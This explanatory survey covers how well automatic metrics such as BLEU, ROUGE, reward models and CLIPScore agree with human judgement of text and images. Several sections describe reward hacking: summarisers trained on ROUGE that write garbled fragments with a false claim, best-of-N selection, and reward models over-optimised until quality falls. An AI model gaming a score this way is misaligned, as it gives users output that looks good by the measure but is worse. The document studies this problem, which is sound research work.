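Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025), in *BALSAM*, ran into this problem when they built a benchmark for Arabic. They first ranked 22 language models using BLEU for translation and ROUGE for everything else. SILMA-9B, a small model, came first. Its answers were terse, like many of the references, while larger models gave explanations. Three people then rated every model's answers to 254 questions, and SILMA ranked 18th on their ratings.

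Arabic grammar makes exact matching harder still. The language writes "the book" as a single word, so an overlap metric treats it as a different word from "book".

The researchers measured agreement with the human ratings separately for 13 kinds of task. The average correlation was 0.11 for ROUGE and 0.13 for BLEU, but ROUGE's ranged from −0.51 in creative writing to 0.54 in sequence tagging, where the model labels parts of a text. BLEU's correlation in creative writing was −0.61.

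As in translation, a few very weak systems can hide this disagreement. *BALSAM*'s published averages for 21 of the models, excluding translation, give a Pearson correlation of 0.55 between the overlap scores and the human ratings. The correlation drops to −0.25 without Mistral Large and DBRX, which people rated far below the rest. This comparison is approximate because the overlap scores cover the whole test set and the human ratings cover only a sample.

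*The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) found a similar conflict in Portuguese. Four language models answered 50 questions about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change, using a text supplied with each question. Native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 4.57 | 3.95 |
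| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 4.46 | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.46 | 4.71 | 4.37 |
| Sabiá-3 | 0.39 | 4.74 | 4.70 |

Sabiá-3, a model developed for Portuguese, had the lowest ROUGE-L score and the highest human ratings, including for relevance and clarity. For individual answers, the correlations of BLEU and ROUGE with human ratings of the four qualities were between −0.11 and 0.05.

Those near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Most answers scored close to 5 for correctness, which left little difference in quality for a metric to detect, and agreement between raters ranged from slight to moderate. GPT-4o's higher ROUGE scores were also partly justified, because the prompt asked for no more than one short sentence and Sabiá-3 tended to write more. The raters weren't asked to judge whether the models had followed that instruction.

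### German law exams

BLEU did much better in *BenGER*, a study of legal reasoning by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026). They collected three solutions to each of 15 German law exam cases: one by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The table gives Pearson correlations with the average of their grades.

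| Metric | All available solutions | The 15 by language models |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 (45 solutions) | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 (45 solutions) | 0.68 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 (22 solutions) | 0.85 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.32 (22 solutions) | −0.01 |

The last two metrics use embeddings. MoverScore works word by word, while sentence embeddings use one vector for a whole text. Researchers scored only 22 solutions with these two, but the second column compares all four metrics on the same texts. BLEU clearly outperformed sentence embeddings there too.

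Fifteen solutions are too few for precise figures. Even with 45, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. But a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Across 180 solutions by language models, a model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with BLEU and 0.28 with sentence embeddings.

BLEU succeeded partly because the reviewers' marking scheme was based on the same reference solution that BLEU used. As in Bhandari and colleagues' study of summaries, the human scores and the metric both measured how much of the reference an output covered. Both might have been lower for a student who reached a defensible result in a different way.

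Good answers also vary less because of the exam's format. German law students learn to state the rule, define its terms, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion, in that order. Two good solutions to the same case will usually cite the same statutes and give the same definitions, so a missing n-gram is more likely to mean a missing legal point.

Length explains some of the agreement. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for it, the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE weakened but didn't disappear. A longer solution can cover more of the issues that earn marks, so length may be partly a sign of quality here.

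Sentence embeddings probably did badly because every solution to a case is about the same topic. *RECOM* had a similar result. Embedding similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones better than any other metric, but it gave all five models almost the same score. Krishnappa and colleagues suggest this happens because the networks learn during training to place related texts close together.

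BLEU's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of legal question. On *BenGER*'s 531 short questions, which ask for a yes or no with reasons, BLEU's correlation with the model judge was 0.13, compared with 0.42 on a large set of published exam cases. The marking scheme was different, which may explain some of the drop. But BLEU also has fewer words to compare in a short answer, and a wrong "yes" or "no" barely lowers the score.

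### Program code

In programming, researchers can check BLEU without relying on anyone's opinion, because they can run the program. Suppose the reference returns the larger of two numbers, a and b:

- Reference: `a if a > b else b`
- Wrong program: `a if a < b else b`
- Correct program: `max(a, b)`

The wrong program returns the smaller number but matches six of the reference's seven symbols. The correct one matches only "a" and "b".

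*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found the same problem in a language model's output. Programs that behaved differently from the reference on at least one input often had higher BLEU scores than programs that behaved the same. The study therefore used unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its results. Unit tests can miss faults that those inputs don't trigger, but they accept any correct program, however it is written.

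### ROUGE as the label of truth

Errors in ROUGE can also spread to other research. Researchers who build hallucination detectors, which try to predict whether a language model's answer is false, need to know which answers really are false. Some have counted an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score against the reference is below a cut-off, usually 0.3.

A false answer can score above that cut-off. If the correct answer is "12 March 1930" and the model answers "12 March 1920", ROUGE-1 is 0.67, so the answer counts as true. A detector that correctly flags the answer as false would be marked wrong.

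*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE's labels with human judgement on 200 answers that the language model Mistral gave to factual questions. Most of the answers ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were false, but it missed many other false answers. A language model used as a judge found considerably more of the false answers.

The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the model judge disagreed, so ROUGE probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. Even so, a study that uses ROUGE to label answers as true or false measures how well a detector predicts ROUGE. A detector could improve on that test by learning to predict word overlap or answer length, without getting better at finding false statements.

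### When overlap carries information

Overlap scores are most informative when the task fixes the content of a good output and leaves only the wording open. In Reiter and Belz's second weather experiment, five of the seven sources expressed the content of the same human forecasts. BLEU's correlation with clarity was 0.86 among those five, compared with 0.58 across all seven. Reiter and Belz also consider overlap metrics less risky for testing programs that only turn fixed content into sentences, because fewer outputs are acceptable.

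If a long output contains a short correct answer, extracting that answer before calculating ROUGE can bring the score closer to human ratings. Al-Matham and colleagues used a language model to do this. ROUGE's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.81 in question answering, but fell from −0.39 to −0.75 in summarisation, where there is no short answer to extract.

When good answers can differ in content, an overlap score is useful only if the references cover most of those answers and are similar in length to the outputs. Writing such references can take a long time. Reiter and Belz estimated that an experienced clinician would need two to three months to write 100 reference reports on babies in intensive care, and that would provide only one reference per case.

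Scoring two other sets of answers can show whether the references are good enough. One set is answers to the wrong questions, which show how much overlap arises by chance. The other is human answers not already used as references. On ELI5, human answers scored lower than those of a system that people liked much less, and unrelated answers could outscore a real system's. A higher ROUGE-L score on ELI5 is therefore very weak evidence that a system's answers have improved.

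## Can a text score rise while readers find the text worse?

Yes, this happened in two studies where researchers trained summarisation systems to raise their ROUGE scores. The scores rose by about 3 points, but readers found the summaries much harder to read. The risk is greatest when developers use a metric as a training target or to pick the best of many outputs, because both methods favour outputs that the metric overrates. But it doesn't always happen. In 2025, researchers trained language models to raise their BLEU scores and got results close to those of training with a model of human preferences.

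### Training on ROUGE

Summarisation models usually learn by predicting the next word of human-written summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, added reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score (the reward) for each output and becomes more likely to write outputs like those that scored well. For each article, their model wrote one summary by always choosing the most probable next word and another by choosing words partly at random. Training made the second summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was higher than the first's, and less probable if it was lower.

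They compared three versions of the model on CNN/DailyMail. Five crowd workers rated each version's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on the reward alone had the highest scores and the lowest ratings. Even its relevance rating fell, although relevance is the quality closest to what ROUGE is supposed to measure.

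One of its summaries is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who couldn't start the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a technical fault. It begins with two readable sentences and then breaks down into fragments, such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It ends with the words "In" and "And", each punctuated as a sentence. It scores 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary version's summary of the same article.

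The fragments supply much of that score. Counted word by word, the two readable sentences alone would score about 31. The rest of the summary adds 26 words, 16 of which match reference words that were still unmatched, and this raises the score to about 52. The published score is 50.00, and the small difference is probably due to how the names were split.

The fragments also contain a false statement. In the reference, Lewis Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" Nico Rosberg at every race. In the summary, this becomes a claim about Button, who wasn't in the race: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." Nearly all of these words match the reference in the same order, and ROUGE-L allows gaps, so neither the wrong name nor the broken sentence lowers the score much.

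Combining the reward with ordinary training raised both the ROUGE scores and the ratings. Paulus and colleagues argue that ordinary training helps because it teaches a model which words naturally follow one another, which ROUGE doesn't measure. They also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found a larger drop in readability with a different model. Three English speakers rated each system's summaries of 50 articles.

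| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The summaries trained on ROUGE-L often began sensibly and then drifted into nonsense. All the reward-trained systems in this study also used some ordinary training, so combining reward training with ordinary training doesn't guarantee readable text.

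The developers could have noticed the problem here before anyone read a summary, because ROUGE-2 fell while the other two scores rose. Garbled word order breaks up 2-grams but leaves single words intact. But ROUGE-2 doesn't always fall in such cases. In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, it rose from 14.81 to 15.75.

The question-answering reward worked better. A program removed a name from a sentence in the article, and a neural network predicted the missing name from the summary. The reward depended on whether the prediction was correct and how confident the network was. The network was trained on natural text, so a garbled summary was harder for it to use. With this reward, relevance improved and readability stayed about the same, although ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.5 points.

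The results also depended on how the rewards were weighted. Scialom and colleagues had set the weights using human ratings from Paulus and colleagues' study. When they instead weighted ROUGE-L and the two question-answering scores equally, giving ROUGE-L a larger share, ROUGE-1 rose to 43.36 but readability fell to 5.94.

### A BLEU gain that people didn't notice

In translation, training on an overlap metric has also raised the score with no visible benefit. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system trained first on human translations and then on a reward similar to BLEU. For each sentence, the reward was the lower of precision and recall, counting n-grams of up to four words. People fluent in both languages rated 500 English–French examples from 0 to 6.

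| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before the reward | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after the reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The researchers offered three possible reasons why the ratings didn't rise: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match quality as people judge it. The evidence isn't enough to tell which of these reasons apply. Between the statistical system and the first neural one, the rating rose by about 0.18 for each BLEU point. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain from the reward should have raised the rating by about 0.14, which could be hard to detect with 500 examples.

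Still, the result led Google's researchers to leave the reward out of their later experiments with the company's own, much larger data. They wrote that they doubted the method improved real translation quality as well as BLEU.

### ROUGE on better summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens to ROUGE as summaries improve. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores summaries by predicting which ones people would prefer. The team then used those scores as the reward for training a summariser.

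Training on human feedback improved the summaries considerably. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate references, 43% of the time. Yet the models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models trained only to imitate, so a team choosing by ROUGE would have kept a model whose summaries labellers liked less.

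Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE on pairs of summaries by the same model. The table shows how often ROUGE, the larger reward model and a second labeller agreed with a labeller's choice.

| Model that wrote the summaries | ROUGE | Reward model | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Imitation, 6.7 billion parameters | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
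| Human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On the best model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with the labellers 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Some of the drop comes from the pairs of summaries being harder to judge, since the labellers also agreed with each other less. On the imitation models' summaries, ROUGE beat chance by 33% to 41% as much as the labellers did. If that share had held, ROUGE would have agreed with the labellers about 54% of the time on the best model's summaries. The measured 49.9% has a standard error of 2.1 points, so ROUGE probably did get worse relative to people.

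### Pushing a score too far

Stiennon and colleagues then used each metric to choose summaries by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This method involves no training, so the results depend only on the metric and N. They tried values of N up to 2,048 and had labellers compare the chosen summaries with the human-written references.

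When summaries were selected from N candidates by ROUGE score, quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than when they were selected by reward model score. Beyond that peak, generating more candidates made the selected summary worse.

Reward models fail in the same way if developers optimise against them hard enough. The team trained a series of summarisers on an early reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last for departing from the original model's way of writing. The summaries improved at first. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The sampled over-optimised summaries were long, poor and full of quirks, though each still gave the rough gist of the post.

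The penalty was based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For best-of-N selection, it has a simple formula:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 3.6 for N = 100 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. The values for the final summarisers trained on human feedback were 14 and 18, and the value for the model that produced the over-optimised samples was about 250. Training can therefore move a model much further from its usual output than best-of-N selection can, which creates more opportunity to exploit a metric's errors.

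### Why choosing by score can lower quality

A simple model shows what to expect from a weak but honest metric. Suppose that score and quality each follow a normal distribution, that each is measured in standard deviations from its average, and that they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. The average quality of outputs with score s is then:

average quality = 0.3 × s

The highest score among 100 random outputs is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the metric's correlation with quality is 0.3, choosing the top-scoring output raises quality by an average of 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75 standard deviations, which is better than about 77% of ordinary outputs. A perfect metric would raise it by the full 2.5. About one in five of the outputs chosen with the weaker metric would still be worse than average.

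A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for ROUGE. In Böhm and colleagues' test on individual news summaries, it was 0.29. Among the summaries that Paulus and colleagues had people rate, Scialom and colleagues found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.18. Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates can be converted to the same scale, because in this model a metric with correlation r orders this share of pairs correctly:

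1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Agreement of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which would make the gain from best of 100 about 0.55.

In this model, average quality always rises with the score, so increasing N always improves quality, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Stiennon and colleagues saw quality fall, so the relation between score and quality must change among the highest-scoring outputs.

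A few bad outputs are enough to cause such a fall. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a jumble of likely words, with a score 5 standard deviations above average and quality 3 standard deviations below average. If the N outputs include a jumble, it almost always has the highest score and is selected.

| N | Gain without jumbles | Chance that a jumble is included | Average gain with jumbles |
|---|---|---|---|
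| 10 | 0.46 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 3% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 63% | −1.54 |

With jumbles, quality peaks when N is roughly 30 to 50 and then falls. At N = 1,000, choosing an output by score gives much worse quality than picking one at random.

An ordinary test of the metric would probably miss the problem. The jumbles lower the overall correlation only from 0.30 to 0.28, and a random sample of 500 outputs has about a 60% chance of containing none. Developers therefore can't use a metric's correlation with human ratings of ordinary outputs to judge how far they can safely optimise the metric. They need people to rate the outputs that optimisation produces.

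Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because when a jumble gets a high reward, training makes similar jumbles more likely. The next round then starts from a model that writes more of them, so a model that hardly ever wrote fragments at first can end up writing them in most of its summaries.

### When BLEU falls and the translation doesn't get worse

The opposite can also happen. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation systems on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a candidate with a reference. A system produced ten translations of each sentence, and training made the one with the highest BLEURT score more probable and the one with the lowest less probable.

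| Language pair | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Anyone judging by BLEU would have thought training had ruined the Japanese system. Crowd workers then compared translations from before and after training. Three workers judged each sentence, and there were 50 sentences for each language pair except Romanian. The table combines the majority votes.

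| Quality | Trained version better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Coverage of the source's meaning | 23% | 60% | 17% |

For Japanese, the votes were nearly even on all three qualities, despite the 8-point drop in BLEU. The workers compared translations with the reference, which should have favoured the version that shared more words with it.

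The evidence that the translations improved is weaker. The trained version won in all three languages only on coverage, and its overall lead was about 35 sentences to 26, which could easily be chance. Shu and colleagues also trained a version on a smoothed form of BLEU, which beat the original on adequacy by 26% to 16%, a wider margin than the BLEURT version's. When workers compared the two trained versions directly, the BLEURT version had only a small lead on adequacy and coverage.

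Shu and colleagues then read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than the original translation, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Most of the improvements came from words closer in meaning to the reference, such as "latest" instead of "modern" where the reference had "recent". BLEU gives no credit for either word. They also found that BLEURT could score two translations very differently when they differed only in a surname, the kind of error that stronger optimisation might exploit.

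Editing translations to sound more natural can have a similar effect. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) trained a model to correct common machine translation errors and make stilted wording more natural. People rated the edited translations higher in every case, even where BLEU fell.

### When training on BLEU works

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU can be a good reward for teaching language models to follow general instructions. This is surprising because overlap metrics usually do poorly on open-ended tasks.

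They first tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had chosen a winner. Stronger language models wrote the references.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives the larger reward model's figure as 75.6%, which would make BLEU's result look even closer.)

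BLEU did much better here than ROUGE did on Stiennon and colleagues' pairs, where ROUGE was right at most 58% of the time. The pairs here were probably easier, because the researchers had left out ties and because responses from different chatbots are likely to differ more than two summaries by one model.

The quality of the references also mattered. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when its single reference came from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 60.9% of the time when it came from a very small model, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. References much longer than the answers also reduced agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement with them was only 69.5%.

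Chang and colleagues then trained three language models on 5,000 prompts, chosen because the model's first answers had low BLEU scores. For each prompt, a model wrote eight answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives average results on four benchmarks, where a model judge rated the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
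| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training on BLEU scores clearly improved all three models. The gains were close to those from training on the reward model, and slightly larger on Llama. Training on a random reward brought little or no improvement, so the gains came from the information in the BLEU scores. On two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B also scored higher for accuracy on an automatic fact-checking metric than the version trained on the reward model.

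The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model 47.5% of the time, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's. Given these results, a collapse like the one in Paulus and colleagues' study is very unlikely, but the test is too small to show that the two kinds of training are equally good.

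Chang and colleagues attribute their success where earlier attempts failed to stronger starting models, better references and better training methods. A modern language model has learned from a huge amount of text and writes fluently before training with the reward begins. Paulus and colleagues' model was far smaller and had learned to write only from news articles and their summaries. Their references were the poorly rated CNN/DailyMail bullet points.

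BLEU may also be harder to exploit than ROUGE-L, because a string of fragments loses most of the longer n-gram matches that BLEU counts but can still get credit for almost all of its words under ROUGE-L.

The training was also light, with only one pass through the 5,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation helps even when further optimisation does harm. Chang and colleagues didn't fully explore longer training, so their results don't show where BLEU would stop being useful. They also warn that BLEU suits some tasks badly, such as mathematics, where two correct answers can look very different.

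### Reward models and metrics

Reward models and metrics do nearly the same job. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that both score outputs in a way meant to match human preferences. Developers use a reward model's score to change a system and a metric's score to judge it. In this sense, Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE as a reward model when they trained on it.

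Researchers in the two fields rarely build on each other's work. In Gehrmann's analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. This can leave useful tools untested. One team that built a benchmark for reward models had concluded that judging difficult translation pairs would need more sophisticated methods, but it hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a learned metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, against the two best models on that benchmark.

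| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English–German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German–English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese–English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The small metric won or nearly tied on translations into Chinese or German, but lost on translations into English. This supports testing both kinds of tool on the same data, but it doesn't show that older metrics are better in general.

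Both also share weaknesses, such as a preference for long or confident-sounding text. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version less than two-thirds of the time, compared with 76% for people.

Gehrmann argues that the two fields should share methods and data but keep their tools separate, because a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). COMET-22 lost its lead over BLEU at WMT in 2025 after developers had tuned many translation systems to learned metrics, and image generators optimised for CLIP similarity face the same risk. Evaluating with a different score from the one used in training helps only if the two scores have different weaknesses. If both favour long answers, a system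 that has learned to pad its text will do well on both.

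## Does CLIP similarity track how well an image matches its text?

CLIP similarity only loosely tracks how well an image matches its text. It can usually distinguish a text that describes an image from one that describes something else, but it is a weak guide to how fully a generated image shows what its text describes. In three studies of generated images, its correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. It seems to work better for comparing images made from the same text. VQAScore, a newer metric based on a model's answer to whether the image shows the text, usually matches human judgement more closely.

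### How CLIP and CLIPScore work

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks called encoders. One turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web and their captions. In training, the encoders learn to place each image close to its own caption and far from other images' captions. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

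cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

Here v is the image's vector, c is the text's vector, v · c is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |v| and |c| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Training works on batches of image-caption pairs. For image i, CLIP gives its true caption this probability:

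exp(s × cos(vᵢ, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s × cos(vᵢ, cⱼ))

The sum covers every caption in the batch, and s is a scaling factor. Training raises this probability and the equivalent probability of picking the right image for each caption.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned CLIP into a metric for image captions:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0)

CLIPScore multiplies CLIP similarities by 2.5 to spread them over roughly 0 to 1, since the observed values mostly lay between 0 and 0.4 and were never negative. The standard version also puts the words "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with people.

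Suppose the vectors had two numbers each, instead of the 512 in the CLIPScore paper's version of CLIP. If the image's vector is (3, 4) and the caption's is (12, −5), then v · c is 36 − 20 = 16 and the lengths are 5 and 13. The cosine is 16/65, or 0.246, and CLIPScore is 2.5 times that, or 0.62.

CLIPScore needs no reference captions, but a variant, RefCLIPScore, uses them. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine similarity with any reference caption. In the example, where CLIPScore is 0.62, a highest similarity of 0.80 would give a RefCLIPScore of 2 × 0.62 × 0.80 / (0.62 + 0.80), or 0.70.

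### Why scores from different CLIP models aren't comparable

CLIP's training depends only on differences between similarities. Suppose the similarities are multiplied by s = 100 and a batch has two captions. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its true caption and 0.25 with the other, the true caption's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. With similarities of 0.80 and 0.75, the probability would be the same. Training therefore doesn't determine how high a good match's similarity should be, and two CLIP models can have quite different ranges. Hessel and colleagues warn that their factor of 2.5 suits only the model they used, ViT-B/32.

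Papers also use the name "CLIPScore" for the plain cosine, or for the cosine multiplied by 100. Otani, Togashi and colleagues report a score of 0.78 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs (*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*). Zhang and Wan (2025) report 25.76 for version 1.5 in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*. If the second score is a cosine multiplied by 100, it equals 0.64 on the scale used for the first. The gap of 0.14 is as large as the one between the highest and lowest scores in Otani and colleagues' comparison. It more likely comes from the choice of CLIP model or settings than from the images.

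### The original validation

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with metrics that use reference captions. Two of these, CIDEr and SPICE, were designed for captions. CIDEr compares n-grams and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the collection. SPICE extracts the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in the captions and measures how many match.

The table gives Kendall correlations with human ratings of individual captions. CLIPScore used no reference captions, while the other metrics used four or five per image.

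| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| CIDEr | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SPICE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

CLIPScore agreed with human judgements more closely than CIDEr and SPICE did on all three sets. The researchers also tested it on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, to check that CLIP hadn't just memorised the test images. For each photograph, they chose the more accurate of two machine-written captions. CLIPScore matched the majority choice 86% of the time, compared with 72% for always picking the shorter caption.

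Another test used pairs of human-written captions for a photograph. When one caption was correct and the other was wrong, CLIPScore was higher for the correct one 99.3% of the time, but when both were correct, it matched the raters' preference only 56.5% of the time. When researchers changed one noun phrase in a correct caption, such as "bicycle" to "motorcycle", CLIPScore was higher for the original 87% of the time.

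CLIPScore did badly when a good caption includes information that the image doesn't show. For news photographs, it matched people's choice between two captions 65% of the time, while BLEU matched it 91%. The test favoured BLEU because raters had to choose the caption closer to the published one, but it also showed a real limit of CLIPScore. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore was higher for a caption that called it a dining room, but raters preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York, whose house tour was the reason for the picture.

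CLIPScore also tends to be higher for literal captions than for livelier ones. When a literal caption was paired with one written with a personality, people found the one with a personality more engaging 65% of the time, but the literal one had the higher CLIPScore 80% of the time.

### From captions to generated images

These tests varied the captions for given images, so good results on them don't establish that CLIP similarity can evaluate image generators, which produce different images for a given text. The formula is the same, but CLIP has to detect faults in the image, such as a missing object or the wrong number of objects, and generated images may not look like the photographs in the original tests.

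Otani and colleagues tested CLIP similarity in 2023 with 1,000 COCO captions. The images came from four image generators and from COCO itself. Three raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the caption.

| Source of the images | Human rating of the match | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 |
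| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 0.68 |

CLIPScore correctly separated the top three sources from the bottom two, but it put the top three in reverse order. LAFITE used CLIP in training, which probably inflated its score, but that doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion scored above real photographs. Otani and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore was already saturated, meaning it could no longer show which of the best generators matched their texts more closely.

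*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 metrics on 2,400 generated images in eight categories. The main types besides CLIPScore were question-based metrics, which use a model to answer questions about the image, such as whether the car is red, and preference metrics, which are trained on people's choices between images. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings of how well the image matches its text.

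| What the text specifies | CLIPScore | Best of the 12 metrics | Type of the best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.77 | questions |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.52 | preferences |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.73 | preferences |
| Position, such as left or right | 0.37 | 0.53 | questions |
| Position in depth | 0.32 | 0.43 | questions |
| Actions and other relations | 0.44 | 0.54 | preferences |
| Number of objects | 0.22 | 0.53 | questions |
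| Several of these together | 0.28 | 0.64 | questions |

CLIPScore ranked from joint fourth for left-right position to tenth for the number of objects. It was also of little use alongside other metrics. When Kasaei and colleagues combined all 12 metrics to predict the human ratings, CLIPScore had a weight of zero in four categories and a negative weight in three.

Two of the metrics take only the image as input, so they serve as a check on the test, like the sentinel metrics in translation. Their correlations stayed below 0.2, which suggests that raters were mostly judging how well the image matched the text rather than how attractive it was.

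The images came from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. Current generators make fewer obvious mistakes, so the figures may not apply to them. No metric was best across the categories, and the correlations for position in depth were low for all 12 metrics.

### How human ratings change the result

Human ratings of images are often weaker evidence than they seem. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on image generation and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Of the 20 that did, 18 gave the number of images or texts tested, but only four said how many people rated each one, and none reported how much the raters agreed.

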